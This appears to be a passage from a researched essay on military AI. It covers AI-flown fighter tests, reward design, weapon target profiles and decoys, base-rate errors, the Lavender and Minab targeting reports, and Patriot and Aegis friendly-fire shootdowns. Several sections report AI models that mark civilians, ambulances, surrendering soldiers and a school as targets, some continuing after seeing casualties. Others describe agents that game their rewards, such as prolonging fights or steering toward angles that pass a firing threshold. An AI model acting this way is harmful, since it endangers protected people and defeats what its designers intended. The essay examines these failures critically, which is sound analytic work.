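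Tests in April 2026 addressed part of Search's criticism. In a programme called HAVE HEAT, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. The tests consisted of 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The Air Force revealed them only in August (D'Urso, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). A parallel programme tested stricter safety rules to keep the aircraft within limits set by its users, Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, and a radar is to follow. Finding and approaching a target with a real sensor is a substantial advance on receiving its position by data link, but an intercept does not test whether the agent can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one.

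The work has also moved beyond a single experimental jet. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying an F-16 from the operational fleet, modified under a programme called VENOM. A pilot on board can change between human and AI control with a switch. These aircraft will be used to test several agents together in combat beyond visual range, where pilots fight with radar and long-range missiles. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and DARPA programme manager, said many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of war and how far people could trust it.

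DARPA expects the results to help human pilots command teams of uncrewed aircraft. The main intended application is the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. In 2024 the service expected to field more than a thousand of them over the following decade. In Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, Sanchez of Skunk Works says that the missile-evasion software could later fly in such a drone, and that skipping intermediate steps and going straight to highly autonomous drones is "highly unlikely" to succeed. A drone has no safety pilot to take over after a trip, so the arrangement that kept risk low in the X-62A tests cannot be used unchanged.

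### Rewards for a team of aircraft

When several aircraft fight together, each agent can score well individually while the team does badly. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) report this problem in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, which describes simulated fights between two pairs of F-16s beyond visual range. In early tests, they rewarded each agent for closing on an opponent or improving its own angle. The agents pursued conflicting goals and left their formation uncovered.

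They replaced this with a reward for the whole team. For every pairing of a friendly and an enemy aircraft, the main term compares how far each one's nose points away from the other:

(enemy's angle − friendly aircraft's angle)/180°.

The team's reward is the average over all four pairings. A friendly aircraft that points straight at an enemy flying directly away contributes the maximum of 1. If the two aircraft are nose to nose, a position that Lockheed Martin's shooters were free to choose, both angles are 0 and so is the reward. A second term adds a bonus for flying faster than the nearest enemy, but only when the angle is already favourable.

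Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots who reviewed the recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training, although the agents were not directly rewarded for cooperating. The evidence for the team reward is limited. Dantas and colleagues say their comparison with individual rewards was informal, and that opponents that never adapted may have made their agents too specialised. The aircraft also stayed at a constant altitude.

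Dantas and colleagues' reward measures position and contains no term for hitting an enemy or losing an aircraft. They report average reward and fight length, and infer from high rewards in short fights that the engagements were decisive. Win rates would test that directly, since a fight also ends early when the agents' own side loses an aircraft. The team plans to add the probability of a kill to the reward.

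Other designs reward both position and results. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) awards 1,000 points for a victory and deducts 1,000 for a defeat. It weights this result at 0.3, positional advantage at 0.4 and avoiding missiles at 0.3, so a win is worth 300 points after weighting. If a perfect position earned one point per step before weighting, an agent could earn as much as a win by holding that position for 750 steps. Prolonging a fight could then earn more than winning it quickly, as with the regenerating shields in StarCraft.

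Developers can catch some of these problems by looking at the reward terms separately. *BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator for combat beyond visual range, records how much each term contributes to an agent's reward and lets a developer switch any of them off. One term penalizes duplicate missile launches, since one missile may be enough for a target. The breakdown could show a developer that an agent was earning most of its reward from position and little from winning. It would not show a factor that nobody had included, such as the airframe stress missing from the early simulations.

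## Sensor signatures and data patterns as stand-ins for lawful targets

Until 2026, the X-62A's opponents sent it their position. An enemy will not, so a weapon has to recognise its target from what its own sensors can measure. Moyes describes the target profile it uses as "always only an approximation of intent". The approximation is better when little else in the area produces the same readings, as is often the case for the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that homes on radar signals.

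### What a radar signal shows

IAI's sales brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes a "fully autonomous and independent" weapon that searches for enemy radars, identifies them and destroys them. IAI says on its website that users can launch it without knowing where the target is. According to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*, the weapon patrols an assigned area and attacks any hostile radar that turns on nearby.

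This kind of seeker receives signals but does not transmit any. Typically it measures a signal's direction, its frequency, and the length and spacing of its pulses, and compares them with a stored list of radar types. If the signal matches one, the weapon dives towards the source. The brochure does not give the Harpy's list or its matching rule.

An air-defence radar's emissions are a good proxy because the radar has to transmit to find aircraft, so the activity that makes it dangerous also makes it detectable. A match is strong evidence that a certain type of radar is operating in a certain direction, but much weaker evidence of anything else.

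The signal is the same whether the radar stands on a bare hill or beside a block of flats, and it does not change when a repair crew or a passing family comes within range of the blast. A lorry-mounted radar that moves at 40 kilometres an hour can also be 40 kilometres from where scouts saw it an hour before. The signal may also be the same whichever army owns the radar, since Russia and Ukraine both operate air-defence systems of Soviet design. Defense Update's word "hostile" therefore applies only if the user knows that the enemy alone is operating that type in the area.

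A radar remains a lawful target when its crew switches it off, but it no longer produces a match. Crews can therefore keep the number of destroyed radars at zero by switching their radars off.

IAI advertises "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" but gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often the Harpy picks the wrong source.

### Heat, magnetism, sound and images

Other weapons rely on other physical properties, and each property has its own false matches.

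| Signature | What the sensor measures | Typical use | What else can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Pressure on a plate | Landmines | Anyone or anything heavy enough |
| Radar emissions | Direction and pattern of radio pulses | Harpy | Friendly radars of the same type, imitation transmitters |
| Heat | Infrared radiation and its shape | Some anti-armour munitions | Civilian lorries, burning wrecks |
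| Magnetic | Disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field by steel | Naval mines | Merchant ships |
| Acoustic | Noise of engines and propellers | Some torpedoes | Ships with similar machinery |
| Image | Patterns of pixels | Some loitering munitions | Anything that resembles the training pictures |

Weight is the crudest sensor signature. Moyes gives trigger weights of 10 kilograms for a mine meant for people and 150 kilograms for one meant for vehicles. A two-year-old child is usually heavy enough to set off the first. Magnetic sensors have a similar weakness at sea, because warships and merchant ships both have steel hulls. Sound can be far more selective, since a weapon could in principle respond only to the noise of one enemy ship. But somebody has to record that ship first, and repairs to its propeller may change the noise.

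A narrow profile misses targets whose readings have shifted a little. Moyes argues that a crude profile needs tighter control over where people use it. His example is a weapon that attacks the heat of any vehicle engine. Its chance of hitting a military vehicle depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. A commander who knows only that it "targets armour" therefore does not know enough to use it lawfully.

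In image recognition, unlike the other methods, nobody writes the conditions for a match. Designers train a network on labelled pictures, and the network's learned numbers together determine what counts as a match. Moyes warns that false matches may not resemble a real target in any way a person would notice, which makes them hard to anticipate. But a picture carries much more information than a weight or a radio pulse, and can show a red cross, a white flag or a child.

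Some people have proposed profiles of what a weapon must not hit, for example "a vehicle's heat, unless a medical emblem is nearby". This would probably spare some ambulances. Moyes objects that the law presumes people and objects to be civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas such a weapon would treat anything without a recognisable mark as non-civilian. Civilians would have to identify themselves to a sensor, and an enemy who learned that an emblem stops attacks would have a reason to misuse it.

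### Decoys

A decoy is built to match the target profile without being the target. The enemy uses it to manipulate the proxy directly, and the weapon still works exactly as designed. Suppose a brigade has ten launchers and thirty dummies that give the same readings. A weapon that attacks every match will use three-quarters of its munitions on dummies, and the count of matches struck will be 40.

Something close to this happened in Ukraine. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones spotted the copies and passed on their positions, so the copies deceived people as well as sensors. An American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to have hit more of these launchers than the United States had sent. The decoys used up Russian missiles and raised the number of hits Russia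 claimed.

An attacker can respond to decoys by narrowing the target profile, and the defender can then build a better dummy. A cheap transmitter that copies a radar's pulses defeats a seeker that measures only pulses. If the attacker adds an infrared sensor, the defender has to add a heat source. Each round costs both sides money, and the balance depends on whether a convincing dummy remains cheaper than the munition that destroys it.

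Concealment makes a real target fail to match the profile. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* quotes a Ukrainian drone pilot who said that Russian troops had attacked in Ukrainian uniforms, and reports that they have also used civilian vehicles and clothing. This endangers bystanders more than a decoy such as a wooden launcher does, because if designers widen the profile to include civilian vans, vans carrying civilians will match too.

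Decoys and camouflage are lawful ruses, but killing or capturing an enemy by pretending to have protected status is perfidy, which is a crime. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* argues that every element of that crime becomes unsettled when machines do the classifying. For example, perfidy betrays an adversary's trust, and it is not obvious that a classifier can trust anyone. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack*, an article on countermeasures aimed specifically at AI, examines the duties of both sides, since a trick that makes a weapon miss its target may make it hit someone else.

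### Objects that stay targets, and people who may not

The ICRC argues that armies should use autonomous weapons only against targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same between activation and strike. A warship will still be a warship in six hours, but a house where troops are sleeping is a military objective only because they are using it. The soldiers could leave within ten minutes, and the house's shape and temperature would hardly change.

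People are harder still, because their protection depends on what they do and what has happened to them. A munition with several warheads might use the heat and outline of a human body as its target profile. Suppose it fires at a group of 100 soldiers, all of them lawful targets, and wounds 20 so badly that they can no longer fight. Those 20 are now *hors de combat* and may not be attacked, but they still match the profile, so the next warhead is as likely to target one of them as anyone else.

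A similar error occurs with tanks, since a burning wreck gives off a lot of heat. A second strike on an empty wreck mainly wastes a munition, but one on a wounded person may kill someone the law protects.

Clearing civilians out of an area does not solve this, because wounded soldiers are still there. Moyes accepts that a weapon aimed at people might be lawful where civilians have been kept out, but he regards the wounded as a separate hazard. He is also not persuaded that designers could write a profile for "enemy combatant", because uniforms, weapons and behaviour can all change, and any group marker produces false matches. He cites reports that American assessments of drone strikes had assumed that "military-age" men were combatants. He asks why, if officials accept age and sex as proof of status when they count the dead, they would not do the same when they choose whom to attack.

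The ICRC reports that armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships in places without civilians, and nearly always with a person able to intervene. Even under these conditions, mistakes happen, as when Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

### Why rare targets produce mostly false detections

To estimate what share of a sensor's detections are wrong, a commander needs to know both its error rate and how common the targets are, which statisticians call the base rate.

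Suppose a district contains 100,000 objects, of which 100 are military targets. A detector finds 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It therefore produces

100 × 0.95 = 95 correct detections, and
99,900 × 0.01 = 999 false ones.

Only 95 of the 1,094 detections, about 8.7 per cent, are correct. Yet the manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy, because the detector classified 98,996 of the 100,000 objects correctly, almost all of them easy cases that nobody wanted to attack.

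In general, if d is the share of targets found, f the share of other objects wrongly flagged, and b the share of objects that are targets, then

share of detections that are correct = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b)).

The same detector gives very different results if people change what surrounds the targets.

| Other objects in the area | Correct detections | False detections | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
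| 99,900 | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 9,900 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 100 | 95 | 1 | 99% |

A radar-homing munition over the open sea falls near the bottom of the table, and a camera that looks for fighters in a city falls near the top. For nine in ten detections to be correct in the full district, a designer would have to cut the false alarm rate from one object in 100 to about one in 9,500.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. If another sensor with the same error rates examined all 1,094 detections, it would confirm about 90 of the real targets and 10 of the false ones, so 90 per cent of the confirmed detections would be correct. But if both sensors flag school buses because buses are large and hot, the second sensor removes none of those errors. A human reviewer could also provide the second check. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 1,094 detections would take about six hours, and the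 benefit depends on whether 20 seconds is long enough to notice something the detector missed.

### Lavender and Gospel

Reports from Israel's war in Gaza describe a person's data being used in much the same way as a radar's pulses. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published them in +972 Magazine and Local Call as *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023) and *'Lavender'* (2024), drawing largely on interviews with unnamed intelligence officers. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommended buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender dealt with people. Both matched data against a profile, but neither fired a weapon, so neither was an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) says the organisation has also documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza, some of which use AI.

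According to Abraham's sources, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known operatives and searched for them in the rest of the population. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, gives examples of features such a machine might use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. A change of address is poor evidence that someone is a militant in a war that drove most of Gaza's people from their homes. One source also told Abraham that the training data had included civil defence workers, which would lead the system to give high scores to people like them.

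The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred people and found that 90 per cent were correctly linked to militant groups. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Sources also said that commanders had allowed strikes on a single junior militant, often at home, that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians.

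The 90 per cent is a share of the people marked, so it already accounts for the base rate. If it held for the whole list, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so Lavender would have wrongly flagged about one in 600 of those who were not militants. That is one-sixth of the rate for the detector in the district example, but it would still have put thousands of people at risk. The check on the sample was for links to a group, which is not the same as being a lawful target at the moment of a strike.

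Target output seems to have become a measure of success as well. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system had produced 100 a day. One of Abraham's sources, from the unit that prepared targets, said its staff felt "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Another described superiors shouting for more targets, and said that on days when too few people scored high enough, the army attacked at a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold lengthens the list but does not change the number of militants in the population. The 90 per cent figure, measured at one threshold, may also not apply at another.

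The army disputed this account. In a statement that The Guardian published in April 2024, it said it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether somebody is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

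Some of the disagreement is about how people used the list, and both sides could be describing the same software. A database becomes a target list in practice if the examination takes only 20 seconds. The army's denial that it uses any predictive system is harder to accept, because a Unit 8200 officer had described a tool that found "dangerous" people by their similarity to known operatives in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. But the figures come from anonymous officers, and the army has released no test results that would confirm or refute them. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) calls on states to stop using AI-generated target recommendations until there are rules for them.

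### An outdated record at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran, the United States struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by July, when lawmakers demanded them. But several news organisations have traced the strike to faulty target data.

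The initial inquiry pointed to an error on the target list, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The building had once belonged to an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed, but recorded this in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. CNN reported, in a story carried by KEYT, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about out-of-date intelligence. Two of CNN's sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

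The database entry stood in for the building, as a signature stands in for a radar, and it was not updated when the building changed. Moyes distinguishes weapons that attack a "what" from weapons that attack a "where and when", and he lists faulty intelligence as one way that attacks on a chosen place go wrong. The Minab strike was an attack of this kind. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, running inside a Pentagon targeting system called Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. It is unclear from published accounts how much AI contributed to the Minab strike. An entry seven years out of date would have misled a human planner too, although a human planner would not have worked through 1,000 targets in a day.

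### Frontier models and images of a battlefield

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, published by the American testing company Vals AI in November 2026, describes an experiment on whether leading AI models would pick out targets in pictures. The experiment covered 14 models from eight developers and had three tasks. In one task, the models marked targets in frames from attack, bomber and observation drones over a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The researchers built the battlefield as a 3D scene with almost 200 camera views and placed civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances among the soldiers. In another task, the models surveyed a battlefield and reported whether people were visible. Each time a model reported people, a strike followed and the model then received a picture of the result. The third task used real satellite images of Minab, where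 the school stands beside a military complex.

Terrill (2026) reported in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that about half the models identified targets as soon as the researchers asked. Vals AI found that, in the drone scenes, models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. The models also marked journalists, according to NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026), a Russian-language report from Israel.

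The survey task reproduced the problem of the wounded soldiers. Models had to say whether a human was visible, which is a much broader profile than "lawful target". When shown the aftermath of a strike, with casualties on the ground, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each answered that there was a human below. The answer was correct, but in this task it amounted to requesting another strike on the same people. Most models continued the task after seeing casualties.

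EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school at Minab as a target in 69 per cent of 32 trials. Three OpenAI models never marked it under the same conditions. Claude made the mistake even though the images, from 2024 and 2025, were several years newer than those the American planners reportedly used.

A model that refuses the whole task never marks the school, so a score of zero may reflect refusal rather than better recognition. Willingness to name targets has also changed between versions. NEWSru.co.il reports that Opus 5.5 named a target in the satellite images in 92 per cent of trials, while Claude Opus 4.5, released a year earlier, did so in only 6 per cent. Running 32 trials on one site measures how consistently a model treats that site, but not how often it would mistake schools for targets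 in general.

Earlier research supports the same conclusion. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) put three older models in command during 90 simulated crises. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. The models based their choices on descriptions of a conflict, so errors in visual recognition cannot explain them.

Vals AI did not measure how accurate the models would be in a deployed weapon or whether their choices complied with the law. Most of its drone pictures were synthetic, and no model had to decide whether to fire. Anthropic told TechCrunch that the tested uses broke its rules and that it was developing further safeguards. OpenAI said it was working to change how its models handle drones.

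General-purpose models are also currently too slow, and need too much computing power, to guide a drone in flight. Vals AI is more concerned that people could use them to label large amounts of battlefield footage, then train a small, fast detector on the labels. If the larger model had labeled ambulances as targets, the detector would learn to do the same, and ambulances would become part of the new weapon's target profile. Its developers would discover this only if they checked the labels by hand.

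## Whether rule-based weapons in service can be gamed

The StarCraft agents learned to keep shooting at regenerating shields by trying many ways of fighting and repeating those that scored well. A rule-based weapon does no such search, so if gaming an objective requires one, specification gaming is a problem for weapons that learn and hardly concerns the air defences that armies already operate.

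The Patriot, an American air and missile defence system, is a good test of that view. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003 it shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Official inquiries investigated the shootdowns, and so did John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the system since the late 1970s and had warned in 1992 against relying on its automatic mode.

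### How Patriot classifies and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station with a small crew. A computer classifies each object the radar tracks, based on the object's flight path and its response to IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The classes include aircraft, ballistic missiles, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars such as Patriot's own.

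Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that in semi-automatic mode Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step, so crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and the Army came to trust it.

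In 2003 Patriot's main task was again to stop ballistic missiles, although batteries could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

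### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the Tornado had just begun its descent on the way back to its base in Kuwait. The crew of a Patriot battery, watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry, describes how one check after another failed.

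| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Flight profile | The descent matched very broad criteria, written to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world |
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The battery sent the question, but the aircraft did not reply |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through another battery |
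| Crew's judgement | The crew had about a minute, and their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system |

The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Accounts differ on how much time the crew had. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction. These figures may measure different intervals. The crew were also poorly prepared to doubt the computer. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army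 briefing that said officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to track other air traffic had "atrophied".

The computer treated the missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile, although it was weak evidence. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. If 5 per cent of friendly aircraft failed to reply, and there were 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile, there would be 200 silent friendly aircraft for each missile. For nine matches in ten to be real missiles, the flight criteria could match no more than about one in 1,800 of those silent aircraft. That seems unlikely, because the British Board called the criteria very broad.

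The Board also counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but it thought a power failure was the most likely reason the Tornado did not reply to IFF signals. If that failure disabled the whole transponder, which sends those replies, loading the codes would have made no difference.

US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British Board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors. Repairing transponders alone would leave the broad criteria in place, so the system could misidentify the next aircraft whose transponder fails.

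### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had them keep their launchers on standby, so the computer could select a target but could not fire. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted the batteries to prepare, and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Only the standby setting had been preventing the computer from firing, so the first available launcher fired.

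In Hawley's account, radar interference had produced a track for a ballistic missile that did not exist. As the interceptor neared the missile's expected position, it activated its own seeker and found an F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command's summary of its investigation gives a different account. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile. They became "increasingly confident" as their reports agreed, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the summary gave no details.

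The accounts conflict on whether the radars were tracking White's aircraft and whether anyone meant to fire, but in each account a second check made people more confident than it should have. Two batteries that apply the same classification rules to similar radar data can easily make the same mistake. The standby arrangement worked only while everyone giving orders remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode.

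The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for it. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

In a similar incident in December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* after strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

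*Gettysburg* carries Aegis, an automated system that tracks objects and controls the ship's weapons. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". IFF and Link 16, the data network shared by ships and aircraft, had been failing for weeks, but the ship's team believed that both were working properly and that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy later found the IFF software problem across its fleet and has spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis since the incident.

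As in the Tornado case, identification was missing and trust was misplaced, but the weapon did not fire automatically. The captain decided to fire, a decision investigators called "neither responsible nor prudent". Requiring a person to authorise each shot therefore gives limited protection if that person relies on the same faulty display.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's public summary, blames too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention the equipment, whereas Central Command named the equipment involved after the Tornado shootdown.

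### The case for calling them errors

The Cove's lesson from Patriot's hit on the Tornado is that "automatic systems will work within the parameters given to them". Patriot received no reward for hitting the aircraft, and it had not found that shooting at friendly jets scored better than sparing them. Skalse and colleagues' test for a hackable proxy compares at least two policies, but a fixed rule is a single policy, and a weapon that follows it cannot switch to another.

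An earlier Patriot failure supports this view. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes how a battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, killing 28 soldiers. A timing error had made the computer's tracking less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. In 2003, Patriot fired when it should not have. Ordinary errors can cause both kinds of failure, whereas a system gaming a count of interceptions would not raise that count by missing a real missile.

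An investigator who treats the Tornado shootdown as a case of gaming will look for an incentive, when the fault lay in criteria that engineers could have tightened. A rule also stays fixed once engineers correct it, whereas a learned agent that loses one exploit may find another in its next round of training, as Tucker Hamilton's imaginary drone did.

### The case for calling some of them gaming

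A rule that never changes is still a proxy, and people around the weapon can look for ways to exploit it. An enemy has the most obvious motive. Decoys exploit fixed target profiles, and an accident in the 1991 Gulf War suggests that an enemy might also trick a weapon into firing on its own side. A British destroyer saw smoke from a burning oil well and warned nearby ships of a possible Iraqi missile. The battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material meant to mislead missiles. Its escort *Jarrett* had a Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and the crew had already set it to engage automatically. According to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, the gun locked on to the chaff and hit the *Missouri* with 20-millimetre rounds, causing what the Navy called "superficial damage".

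Nobody planned this, but an enemy who understood it could try to make one ship fire on another. Such exploitation is a real weakness of fixed rules, but it is a poor explanation of the two Patriot shootdowns, because the published findings do not attribute either to Iraqi deception.

There is better evidence of gaming inside the Patriot programme. American air defences must operate under "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody has ever clearly defined. In his experience, officials and developers consider the requirement met even with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The Army also judged crews' readiness by how well they performed set drills. Its board of inquiry later called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

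The tests had a similar flaw. Hawley found that trials before the war had exposed the misclassification problem, but software upgrades did not fully correct it and crews did not learn about it in training. Developers assumed that operators would compensate, and no test checked whether they could. When trials showed operators struggling, the usual response was to call it a training issue to fix later, so a new version of the software could go forward with the problem unsolved. The training was rarely fixed afterward.

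In each of these examples, people met a requirement as written while defeating its purpose, which is specification gaming even if nobody intended it. *Machine Failing* offers the explanation that contractors build software to specifications the military sets at the start, and that operators try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. The software can then meet every technical requirement and still not do what its operators need.

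The two positions are compatible because they concern different actors. Patriot's computer made an error, and the organisation that certified the computer and its crews had used scores as a proxy for safety. Tighter criteria would correct the computer's error, but the next upgrade could still pass a test that leaves out the crew.

### Learned parts inside fixed rules

Learned components make it harder to distinguish errors from gaming. Suppose a drone may fire only if its image classifier is at least 90 per cent confident that an object is a launcher. An engineer set the threshold, but training determined which images pass it. Retraining the classifier changes what the weapon will attack, even though the written rule stays the same.

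A learned planner could go further and exploit the rule. Imagine that a civilian lorry looks enough like a launcher to pass the threshold from 5 per cent of viewing angles. A drone that looks once has a 5 per cent chance of firing on it. If the drone can look from 20 different angles, and each look is independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 per cent.

A rule-based drone that circled the lorry would run the same risk, but its designers would have chosen the circling pattern. A planner rewarded in training for each engagement, however, could learn which angles tend to pass the threshold and steer the drone to them, gaming the engagement rule without breaking it.

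Fielded weapons do not appear to have reached that stage. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that American military AI still consists mostly of narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Drone autonomy is improving but "still requires significant pilot involvement". This suggests that machine learning mainly affects how systems sort and recognise things, while people or written rules still control most other functions.

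It is hard to be more specific about individual weapons. Steckler's paper calls Merops, an anti-drone system that NATO demonstrated with live fire in Poland in November 2025, "AI-powered", which could mean that training shaped its target recognition, its flight path or both. The role of training in loitering munitions is no clearer, since Bode and Watts found hardly any references to AI in their catalogue. The agents that have flown the X-62A and other F-16s did learn to manoeuvre, but those flights were tests.

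It is also unclear whether any weapon in service learns during operations. One that did could change after its last test and before its next shot. If a weapon is retrained between missions, engineers can test the new version before anyone uses it, but earlier test results are weaker evidence about how the new version will behave.

### Testing rules and testing trained policies

Ordinary trials are a poor way to find faults like Patriot's. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 ordinary sorties would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing a shootdown.

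For a fixed rule, testers should instead create the rare conditions deliberately. They could fly an aircraft without a working transponder towards a battery that has lost contact with its headquarters, and have the aircraft descend like a missile. Treating each of the British Board's eight contributory factors as either present or absent gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, few enough to simulate them all. Real conditions vary by degree, so the simulations would not cover every case, but they would show which safeguards depend on one another.

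Tests have to include the crew. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board recommended training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". He reports that when the Army tested upgraded Patriot software after the war, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". Similar incidents continued in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

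A trained policy needs adversarial testing as well as a checklist. A second program can vary the terrain, targets and communications to find cases where the agent scores well but the mission fails. People then need to watch those runs, because in StarCraft they could not tell from a high score alone that the game's built-in AI was fighting on behalf of the learned agents. Such a search can't prove that no exploit exists, and testers have to repeat it whenever the policy changes. Steckler recommends that the Pentagon invest in test environments and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and warns against gutting its testing capacity.

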